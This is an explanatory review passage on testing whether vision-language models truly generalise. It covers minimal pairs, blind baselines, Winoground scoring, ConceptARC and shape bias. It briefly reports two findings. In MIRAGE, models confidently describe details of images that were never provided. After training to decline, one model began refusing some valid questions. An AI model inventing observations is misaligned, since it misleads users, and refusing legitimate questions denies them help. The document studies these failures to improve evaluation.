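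These results are compatible because Wiedemer and colleagues used plausible real scenes, in which recognising most of the objects may be enough to find the caption, while Qu and Xie deliberately included very unlikely pairs. CLIP can evidently recombine familiar objects, but less reliably as the pair becomes less likely.

Actions seem to be harder to recombine than objects. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, sorted kitchen actions by whether the verb and noun had occurred together in a video model's training data. When the model had to find the video that matched a description, it scored 24.3 out of 100 on familiar pairs. It scored about as low on new pairs of familiar words (14.9) as on pairs with at least one new word (15.0).

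Guo and Wray then trained a version of the model that could adjust each caption's score according to how often its words and word pair had occurred in training. With the true counts, the model's score for finding captions rose from 32.9 to 33.7, but it did not get better at preferring "cut onion" to "wash onion" or "cut tomato". Familiarity can therefore raise a benchmark score without the model getting better at matching actions to objects.

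### Does the relation hold for newer models?

For CLIP-type models, the relation still held in the 2026 work on sampling. The evidence for newer, conversational vision-language models is thinner and more mixed. Kamath and colleagues tested spatial relations, counting, negation and order in time, four skills that people seldom mention in captions. Their CLIP models scored between 26% and 31% on spatial relations, where guessing gives 25%, and neither more data nor larger models helped. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, both scored about 98%. Negation remained difficult; the best score was 64.7%, from OpenAI's o1.

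A skill that is rare in web captions can therefore become reliable in later models. Their developers may have added training data for it, as the Molmo team did for counting and position in its open model, but outsiders can't check this for closed models. All the models in this comparison are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the results don't show how strongly frequency limits current systems.

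### When the training data are secret

One option is to use public data as a stand-in for undisclosed training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept counts in four public datasets correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97. Qu and Xie used LAION-400M counts to predict the results of a LLaVA model built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, and found gaps of 10 and 13 points between likely and unlikely pairs. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses Google Books instead, linking the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on each emotion to how often its name occurs there. Such stand-ins can identify concepts that are probably rare, but they can't establish that a concept is absent, and they fail if the developer deliberately collected examples of it.

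A model cannot have been trained on photographs taken after its training cut-off, the date when the developer stopped collecting data, provided that date is right and later fine-tuning used nothing newer. The upload date is weaker evidence than the capture date, because people repost old pictures. Udandarao and colleagues limited their web searches for the Let It Wag! test set to images from after January 2023, and acknowledged that this reduced overlap with training data but did not rule it out. Even if a photograph of a white mug is new, the model may have seen many similar ones, so this method can show only that the exact image is unseen.

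A private test set keeps the questions and answers off the web, so a model cannot have memorised the answers unless someone leaks them. But running the test on a company's servers gives the company the questions, so testers should be more suspicious of reused items than new ones. Private items can still closely resemble public ones, and outsiders cannot check the private items for errors.

Inventing objects and words gives stronger evidence that a task is unseen. A tester might 3D-print an odd-shaped tool, give it a made-up name, explain what it is for and ask the model to find it in a cluttered drawer. The model can't have learned that name for that object if the tester has checked that the word is new and kept the design private. The model may still succeed because the tool resembles a bottle opener, or because the tool is the only strange thing in the drawer. Adding several other invented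 objects to the drawer would remove the second shortcut. If the tester explains the name with a picture of the tool, the test is no longer zero-shot in the strict sense.

Duplicate searches look for copies of the test items. One method, perceptual hashing, reduces each picture to a short string of bits that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, so similar strings indicate likely copies. Udandarao and colleagues used it with a threshold of 10 bits to avoid counting the same picture twice within Let It Wag!, but this did not test for overlap with training data. Only the developer can run that test on a secret dataset. Other people can search the web or public datasets, where a match proves that the item was available to the developer, but finding no match is only weak evidence that the item is unseen. Hashing also misses a second photograph of the same object taken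 from another angle.

### A worked protocol: RDT2

Robot tests can control novelty more directly, because the tester chooses the room and the objects. RDT2 is a vision-language-action model that learned to move from more than 10,000 hours of recordings of people using hand-held grippers, with no recordings of robot movements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RDT2*, tested it without fine-tuning on new scenes, objects, instructions and robot bodies, all at once:

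- They set up three laboratory scenes that were absent from the training data, with constant lighting.
- They bought new objects for the test and used more than 100 of them.
- They compared the test instructions with the training set and removed duplicates.
- They ran the model on two commercial robot arms, the Franka Research 3 and the UR5e.
- They ran 256 trials of each task under a fixed rule for success. In the picking task, for example, the robot had to lift the correct object at least 10 centimetres and hold it for three seconds.

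With 256 independent trials, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 3 percentage points. That error reflects chance variation within the test, but three scenes are too few to represent homes in general.

Checking the steps in the first table shows that the novelty is uneven. The images and individual objects were new, but a newly bought bottle may be identical to one in a training home, and bottles, towels and keyboards are familiar categories. The instructions were newly worded, but many may have been paraphrases of familiar requests, since Liu and colleagues used automatic rewording to produce both training and test instructions. The tasks (picking, placing, wiping, shaking and pressing) all occurred in training.

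The model had not been trained to control these arms, but they carried the same camera as the training device, had a gripper of the same shape, and started from a position that reproduced the usual training view. The model's training also included questions about robot videos, so robots were not entirely new to it visually.

Liu and colleagues describe the success rate as "not high", but the successes are good evidence that the model can handle several changes together. The failures are harder to interpret, because the new object, wording, room or arm could have caused any of them. To find the cause, a tester would first run the same tasks with familiar objects in a familiar scene, then change one thing at a time. The test as run supports the claim that RDT2 can sometimes perform familiar actions on new objects of familiar kinds, in new rooms, using a new arm with a familiar gripper.

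## Minimal pairs and tests without the image

A model can reach the right answer through a shortcut even on a task that is new to it. The photograph of a cow on a beach exposed one such shortcut, but it differs from a pasture photograph in many ways, which leaves room for other explanations. A minimal pair leaves much less room for them because its two test items differ only in the feature that decides the answer.

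### How Winoground scores a pair

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built 400 test items by hand, each with two photographs and two captions. Both captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model gives every combination of caption C and image I a number, s(C, I), for how well they match. If C₀ belongs to I₀ and C₁ to I₁, the model passes an item under these conditions:

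- text score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁)
- image score: s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀)
- group score: all four inequalities hold.

The text score therefore requires the right caption for each photograph, and the image score requires the right photograph for each caption.

If a model assigns the four numbers at random, without ties, each inequality in the text score holds half the time. The two inequalities have no numbers in common, so both hold with a probability of ½ × ½ = 25%. The same goes for the image score. The four inequalities in the group score share numbers, so they aren't independent. They all hold exactly when the two correct combinations have the two highest numbers. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be highest, so the probability is 1/6, or 16.7%.

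Here is an item with invented numbers:

| | Photo of a cup on a book | Photo of a book on a cup |
|---|---|---|
| "the cup is on the book" | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| "the book is on the cup" | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The model passes the text score because the right caption scores higher for each photograph (0.31 against 0.28, and 0.36 against 0.34). It fails the image score because "the cup is on the book" scores higher with the wrong photograph (0.34) than with the right one (0.31), and it therefore fails the group score. The second photograph scores higher with both captions, perhaps because it is sharper, and the effect of word order is too small to offset this.

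Models that rely on shortcuts do worse on this test than models that assign random numbers. A model that ignores the photographs gives each caption the same number with either photograph, so it can't rank C₀ above C₁ for one photograph and below it for the other. A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same number. Both models score zero on all three measures. If each photograph counted separately, the first model could get half the answers right by always choosing the same caption.

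The original results, in per cent, were:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Best model on each score | 38.0 | 20.5 | 14.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

Every model scored below chance on the image and group metrics, which suggests a consistent bias more than random guessing. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and similar lighting, most models had a group score of zero. Thrush and colleagues took this to mean that the models always chose the same photograph regardless of the caption, or the same caption regardless of the photograph.

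The items also test more than word order. All ten crowd workers accepted the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs, although the experts who wrote the item preferred one. On items that depend on such subtleties, the human group score was only 41%. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) examines these extra demands, and *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

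### Higher scores from a different rule

Scores have risen a great deal since 2022, partly because models improved and partly because researchers changed the scoring. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, put the previous best group score at 58.75%, which took GPT-4V and elaborate prompting. They measured 69.75% for GPT-4.1 under the original rule. They then replaced the four inequalities with one:

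s(C₀, I₀) + s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁) + s(C₁, I₀)

Under this rule, the model passes if the correct pairing of captions and photographs has a higher total than the incorrect one. The model now passes the cup-and-book item, since the correct pairing totals 0.31 + 0.36 = 0.67 and the incorrect one totals 0.34 + 0.28 = 0.62. GPT-4.1's score rises to 91.38%, above the crowd workers' 85.5%.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates what models can do, because a model that finds the right pairing can pass the original test after further training on that pairing. Summing the scores for each pairing cancels out irrelevant differences, such as one photograph being sharper, but it also raises the chance level from 1/6 to 1/2 and uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of the photographs. The crowd workers didn't have that information, since they saw one photograph and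 one caption at a time.

A simple correction for chance is (score − chance) / (100 − chance). It gives GPT-4.1 about 64% under the original rule and 83% under the new one. Crowd workers also get 83%, but under the original rule, and would probably do better under the new one. The result is good evidence of progress but weak evidence that GPT-4.1 surpasses people. The correction matters even more for a small CLIP model, whose score rises from 7.25% to 60%, because it reduces that 60% to 20%.

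Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on their own most confident pairings of photographs and captions from the test set. This raised the score of SigLIP-B16, a relative of CLIP, from 67% to 72.5% without using the correct answers. The higher score isn't comparable with a zero-shot score, because the model had been adapted to the test set. When they pooled all the photographs and captions and looked for the best overall matching, SigLIP-B16 got 44% right before any fine-tuning. A model that used the objects in a photograph to narrow the captions to the right two, then guessed, would get about 50%, so 44% isn't evidence of sensitivity to word order.

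These scores are hard to update because the method requires the probabilities behind a model's answers, which GPT-5 did not supply in September 2025. The researchers instead used GPT-4.1, which is now far behind the leading models. Those models may do much better.

### Wrong captions that text alone gives away

Winoground's 400 items are too few for detailed comparisons. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 items made with software. Each item has one photograph, its correct caption, and one or more wrong captions made by rearranging the correct one's words. For example, "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse". The model has to pick the correct caption from two in the tests of relations and attributes (chance 50%), and from five in the tests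 of word order (chance 20%).

In ARO and similar benchmarks, a model can often reject the incorrect caption without seeing the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed this with two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher rating beat 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from these benchmarks.

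The flaw also made a training method look better than it was. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed fine-tuning CLIP on rearranged captions to teach it to reject them. When Hsieh and colleagues tried this with swapped words, accuracy on swaps made by the old method was 94%, compared with 69% after ordinary fine-tuning. On more natural swaps, accuracy was 76% compared with 71%, so most of the gain had apparently come from learning to recognise clumsy captions.

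To get those more natural captions, Hsieh and colleagues rebuilt the test in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote wrong captions by replacing, swapping or adding an object, attribute or relation, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical.
2. People removed any "wrong" caption that was in fact true of the photograph.
3. For each remaining item, the researchers subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility rating from the right one's, and did the same for grammar. These two differences place the item on a grid. For every cell, the researchers kept as many items as in the opposite cell, where both differences have the reverse sign.

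On the 7,512 items left after the third stage, the two text-only models gave the right caption the better rating only about half the time. This was inevitable because the researchers had used the same two models to select the items.

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, tested other text-only models and found that they could still easily pick SugarCrepe's correct captions without the image. One cue was length. A language model's log-probability for a caption is the sum of one term per token, and each term is zero or negative, so longer captions usually get lower totals. Some of SugarCrepe's wrong captions are made by adding an object or attribute, and choosing the caption with the higher total was right on over 90% of those items. A captioning model that received no images at test time scored even higher overall, especially after fine-tuning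 on captions from the same source as SugarCrepe's correct ones.

| Test | Chance | Best of 17 CLIP models | Best text-only result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50% | 53.9% | 61.7% |
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 63.4% | 82.6% |
| ARO, word order in MS-COCO captions | 20% | 44.9% | 74.3% |
| SugarCrepe, average of seven item types | 50% | 81.9% | 82.4% |

Filtering with one model removes only the cues that model detects. On items with an added object, the grammar model used to filter SugarCrepe scored 46%, while another model from the same family scored 97%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, offering several of each, and using group scoring. Winoground avoids this problem because every caption is right for one photograph and wrong for the other, so no property of the text alone can identify the right answer.

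Testers need to choose images with the same care. For *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) photographed the same objects in different arrangements, such as a dog under a table and then on top of it. A model that had nearly matched people on a standard question-answering test got only 56% on the new benchmarks. Testers can also alter images so that they contradict expectations. To test a robot, they can keep the scene the same and change the instruction.

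### Answers about images that aren't there

Most image benchmarks consist of single questions, not pairs. The basic check for these benchmarks is a blind baseline, which is the score a model gets without the image.

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) also found that 14 vision-language models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases.

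A model that describes a missing image has failed to detect that it is missing, but may still use the images it does receive. More seriously for testers, four leading models of the time kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six widely used benchmarks without the images. Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had learned patterns in that benchmark's questions, which would not help a patient.

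The wording of the blind test affects the result. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it acts as if an image were there. That explanation is uncertain, but testers should use exactly the same prompt with and without the image, because asking the model to guess can make a benchmark look sounder than it is.

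Replacing the image with a blank one isn't always enough, because a real but mismatched image, such as the wrong chest X-ray, is a harder control. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that stopped a model from answering questions about blank images. The trained model still sometimes answered when given the wrong image of the right kind, and it began refusing some valid questions.

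### Subtracting the blind score

The simplest correction is

gain = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

On MicroVQA, a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% (456 correct answers) without them. The images raised its score by 17.7 percentage points, about 31% of the 56.2 points between its score without them and a perfect score.

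The gain is an average, so it can hide changes in both directions. If images correct 200 answers and spoil 50, the gain reflects only the net 150. It is better to compare the answers question by question and report how many were right both with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this kind of comparison but treats it as indirect evidence, because the output alone isn't enough to tell whether a model used the image. For example, a model might read the correct answer from the image on a question it could have guessed without it.

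Images can also make answers worse. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete words are on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with people's. For abstract words, a related photograph raised the typical error of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.73 to 0.95. For concrete words, its error was 0.62 with a matching photograph, 0.76 with no image, 1.18 with a white image and 1.97 with a photograph meant for another word. The matching photograph therefore reduced the error by 0.14 compared with no image and by about 1.35 compared with the wrong photograph, so a report of a gain should state which comparison it uses.

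Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The method is a reasonable way to find questions that depend on the image, but the new score understates the model's visual ability. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions (1 − 0.8³ = 49%), so the filter would remove good questions too. The remaining questions are also ones where the text led all three models to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

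Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even those comparisons need caution. Two models swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but they finished only one or two points apart on about 500 questions, and chance could explain a gap that small.

### The same question in other words

A model that passes a minimal pair may still depend on the form of the question. Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* using TableTest, a set of computer-generated pictures of objects on a table. They made every two-object arrangement of 64 objects, 4,032 in all. The three models could name at least 96% of the objects when shown each one alone, so recognising them was not the difficulty.

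The researchers asked about left and right in eight ways. These are some of the results for the two better models:

| Task | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether A is to the left or right of B | 98% | 85% |
| Judge a statement true or false | 86% | 95% |
| Choose a correct statement from four | 86% | 84% |
| Choose an incorrect statement from four | 44% | 43% |
| Fill in both objects in "The … is to the left of the …" | 26% | 39% |

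Some of these tasks are harder to get right by guessing than others, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But two of the four statements were always correct and two incorrect, so guessing gives 50% whether the model has to choose a correct statement or an incorrect one. The drop from about 85% to below 50% is therefore a real effect of the wording. When a written description replaced the picture, both models chose an incorrect statement, as instructed, about 85% of the time. They could evidently follow the instruction, but not reliably when it came with an image.

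Accuracy also varied within a single task. Across the three models, accuracy on true-or-false questions was 79% when the statement used "left" and 75% when it used "right". It was 88% for true statements but 66% for false ones. The third model, InstructBLIP, got 73% of the true statements right but only 23% of the false ones, which suggests a bias towards answering "true". Its overall score was 50%, as expected from guessing. If nine in ten statements had been true, the same accuracy on each type would have given it an overall score of 68%.

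All three models are open and now old. Other models of about the same age, such as Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were already nearly perfect on a different test of spatial relations, but similar biases persist in some later models. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reports accuracies of 72% to 93% on left-right questions for models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families. Mirroring a picture should reverse the answer, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to the original and the mirror image 46% of the time, mostly "left".

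Commercial models had stronger biases on eye-test charts, whose symbols point in one of four directions. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports that versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok all read right-pointing symbols almost perfectly. In its fast mode, Gemini read 11% of those pointing left, 1.4% of those pointing down and none of those pointing up. Its average across the four directions was close to the 25% it would get by always answering "right". Grok's weaknesses largely disappeared when it reasoned before answering, so testers should also record which mode a model used.

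The answer format also still matters. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a set of 1,400 spatial questions about realistic scenes, scores fell by roughly 10% to 25% when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Part of that drop is the loss of lucky guesses. The best model on the written version, GPT-5-mini, scored 41%, compared with 65% for people. These three studies show that related weaknesses persist in models newer than the three in TableTest, but because none of them repeats TableTest's eight wordings, they don't show how much wording affects the newer models.

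### A checklist for the tester

1. Balance the answers. Make "left" and "right", or "true" and "false", correct equally often, and report accuracy for each answer separately.
2. Swap the order. Ask about "the cup and the book" and "the book and the cup", present the answer options in both orders, and mirror the image where this reverses the answer. Give credit only when the model gets every version right, and recalculate the chance level for that rule.
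3. Run the test blind. Use the same prompt without the image, then with a wrong image of the right kind. For tests with a choice of captions, also try several text-only models and a rule that always picks the shorter caption.
4. Use equivalent wordings. Ask each question in at least three ways, including one that requires the model to reject a false statement. Report the worst result alongside the average.
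5. Have people check for ambiguous items. Show several people both images and both captions together, and remove the items they disagree about before running any model, so that the model's answers can't influence the selection.

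## Testing one concept across many instances

A minimal pair can show that a model told a cup on a book from a book on a cup. It can't show that the model has the concept "on", because the model may still fail on other arrangements that the word covers. To see how little one right answer proves, suppose a tester draws items at random from a category and the model gets all n of them right. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result is

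1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one item this is 95%, for ten items 26%, and for 100 items 3%.

Random sampling also misses the most informative items. Most photographs of cups show ordinary cups, so a random sample of a hundred may contain no collapsible silicone cup and will contain no cup-shaped plant pots. A tester therefore has to choose items deliberately from four groups: typical members, odd members such as the silicone cup, lookalikes such as the plant pot, and members shown by a single cue, such as the black silhouette of a mug.

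### Puzzles that share one concept

Bongard problems, named after the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard, test a concept with a set of pictures. Six pictures follow a rule, six others break it, and the solver has to find the rule. The original problems used simple drawings and contrasts such as large versus small or inside versus outside. Newer collections use photographs.

The six negative pictures are meant to rule out rules that are too broad. In one example from *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025), the positive pictures show birthday cakes with candles. A vision-language model proposed the rule "contains candle or candles", which also fits one of the negatives. On three photographic Bongard collections, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, sorted new pictures with 60.5%, 59.2% and 47.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

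Wüst and colleagues then limited the model's task to listing the objects, properties and actions in each picture, and a separate program searched for a logical rule that fitted the examples. InternVL3-8B's average over five datasets rose from 57.4% to 70.9%. The model had evidently recognised more in the pictures than it could combine into a rule by itself.

A single Bongard problem still tests only one version of a concept. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev and colleagues (2023) wrote ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, including "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". They took the format from François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is better known as a test of general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid. For "inside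 and outside", the solver might have to recolour the shapes within a frame in one puzzle and delete them in another. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 30 items per concept and 480 in all. Moskvichev and colleagues designed the puzzles to be easy for people, so a failure is more likely to reflect trouble with the concept than the difficulty of the puzzle.

### Right answers from unintended rules

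A model can get 30 answers right using the wrong rule. To check for this, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to give both the finished grid and the rule behind it, in words, for every ConceptARC item. They then sorted the rules by hand into three classes: intended rules, which capture the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind; unintended rules, which fit all the examples in some other way; and incorrect rules, which don't fit the examples.

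In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels that appear only in the text version of the puzzle, where each cell is a digit from 0 to 9. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent numbers and chose the second smallest of them. This happened to give the right grid, so a score based on grids alone would count it as a success.

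These are the results with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python, in per cent:

| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, image | Intended rules, image | Correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 14.4 | about 19 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | about 7 |

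The last column is for text input for the models and pictures for people, who saw only pictures. Given text, o3 scored slightly higher than people. But if about 27% of its correct grids came with the wrong kind of rule, it solved at most about 55% of the items in the intended way.

With images, by contrast, grid accuracy understates the models' grasp of the concept, because all three found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Part of the problem was visual, since the models often misjudged the size of the grid. Python helped o3 most, probably because the model could use image-processing software to read the cells. Without Python, o3 scored only 5.6% on images. Mitchell (2023) had already found a gap between text and images in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, which reported that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did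 substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version.

Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the model's stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules are reasonable evidence of how a model reached its answers, though it may not have actually used them. The rules also varied between runs: when the researchers repeated 48 items three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe a model's overall tendencies better than its handling of any particular puzzle.

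The true gap between o3 and people in the use of unintended rules could be a good deal smaller than 27% to 7%, because roughly 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. People also weren't given the colour numbers that could have misled them. Beger and colleagues accept that people given the digits might take some of the same shortcuts, but reply that success on the digits is what others had presented as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

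### Solving one input and solving all ten

ConceptARC has only three test grids per puzzle and has been online since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems with a program that generates new puzzles. They produced 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle, and checked them all by hand. An independent annotator who saw the puzzles without their labels picked the intended concept for 96.75% of them.

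The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids in text form. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%. If the model solved all ten grids when it had a puzzle's rule and none when it lacked it, both figures would be about 63%. If each grid were an independent trial with a 63.5% chance of success, they would be nearly 100% and about 1%. The actual figures lie between these extremes, and the model solved some but not all of the grids in about 70% of the puzzles.

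Some of those partial results may be slips, since a single wrong cell counts as a failure. Others probably come from rules that are only partly right. To explore this, Mondorf and colleagues trained a very small network from scratch on the puzzles' worked examples. With three examples per puzzle, it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it fully solved 58.3% and got 77.4% of the grids right, more than any of the large models. With more examples, fewer wrong rules fit them all. The small network was tested on new grids from puzzles it had trained on, so its success doesn't show a wider grasp of the concepts.

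Accuracy also differed greatly between concepts, which an overall average would not show. Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3% on "centre", 58.0% on "inside and outside", 36.3% on "same and different" and 33.3% on "count". The counting puzzles may be unusually hard, because the generator shows counts as coloured stripes laid over the grid, whereas the original benchmark mostly used separate bars.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity on different puzzles to see whether puzzles with something in common produced more similar activity than puzzles without it. At the layer where the effect was strongest, this was true in 73.4% of comparisons for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving, and in 64.5% for puzzles that shared a concept (chance is 50%). The model's internal grouping thus seems to follow what happens to the shapes more closely than relations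 such as "inside". The researchers did not test whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

### Familiar things with one part changed

Puzzles made of coloured cells draw on little of what a model knows about the world, and a model can use that knowledge as a shortcut. For example, a model asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has can answer "four" without counting, and on ordinary photographs it will nearly always be right.

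In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things in which the usual count was wrong. They gave four-legged animals a fifth leg and birds a third, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chess boards and other familiar designs. They asked five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count the legs, stripes or pieces. The models' accuracy was 100% on the unaltered versions, but averaged about 17% on the altered ones and about 2% on the altered animals.

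In about three-quarters of the errors, the model gave the number that would have been right for the normal animal or logo. Telling the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. The perfect score on ordinary pictures was therefore no evidence that the models had counted anything, since a model could have earned it from the animal's name without the image.

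A low score on altered pictures doesn't prove that expectation is the only cause, because a model may also be bad at counting thin, overlapping legs. A useful control is the same kind of count on an invented creature with no usual number of legs. If the model correctly counts five legs on the invented creature but answers "four" for the altered dog, expectation is probably the cause. The five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so anyone testing a current model should reuse the design with new pictures rather than rely on the published percentages.

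### Recognition by overall shape

Removing cues is another way to find out which ones a model needs. A silhouette of a cat keeps the outline but removes the fur, eyes and background, while a close-up shows only the fur.

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a comparison of people and neural networks in the journal *iScience*. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 neural networks of many designs. Some versions were solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In a third kind, many small objects filled the frame, which kept the inner details but destroyed the typical outline.

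No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. When recognition depended on the overall silhouette alone, the networks consistently did worse than people. Some of their mistakes were bizarre, such as labelling cats as a "crossword puzzle" (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026).

The usual explanation is that networks rely on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) proposed this for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition at the time, and pointed out that small patches of texture contain enough information to identify the objects in ImageNet. The best-known evidence comes from cue-conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The tester records which of the two the network names, and calculates

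texture bias = texture answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that five high-performing networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. Their texture bias, the share of these answers that named the texture, was therefore 44%. People told to go by shape were right in 87% of trials. The networks had no such instructions, so the two tests were not identical. But even if both shape and texture answers count as correct for the networks, they score about 61%, well below the result for people.

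The ratio has a serious weakness, because it ignores how often the network recognises either cue. A network that named the shape in 3.5% of trials and the texture in 2.7% would have the same texture bias of 44%, despite recognising almost nothing. Researchers from Trento and BIFOLD, an AI research institute in Berlin, have also found conceptual and methodological weaknesses in the original cue-conflict experiment. Kato and colleagues avoid the problem with the ratio by presenting each cue by itself and measuring how often the network recognises the object.

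*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also measures shape recognition directly, using pairs of pictures made of the same small pieces, arranged to form a different object in each. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects, which it can't do from texture alone. Scores varied widely across the 86 models tested. The best included DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and two relatives of CLIP, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP.

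The two results are compatible, since a network can be much better than its rivals at using shape and still be worse than people. They count against treating texture bias as a fixed property of neural networks. Both studies tested image recognition, so their results may not apply to conversational vision-language models. Many of these models process images with a network of the SigLIP or CLIP type, but they add a language model that may correct that network's errors or introduce new ones. A tester who wants to know how such a model handles silhouettes should therefore test it on some.

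### Correct definitions, incorrect use

A quicker way to test whether a model understands a concept is to ask it for a definition. Teachers often test students this way, and it works to the extent that people who can define a concept can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argued in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that it is unsafe to assume the same of language models. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

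Their formal idea starts with an interpretation of a concept, f, which assigns 1 to every example that belongs and 0 to every example that doesn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation and H the set of all interpretations, right and wrong, that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions with this property:

if f is in H and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

In other words, people's misunderstandings are limited enough that anyone who answers the questions in S correctly must understand the concept. A good exam is a keystone set for students. A model's interpretation may lie outside H, however, so it can agree with f* on all of S and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call each such error a potemkin.

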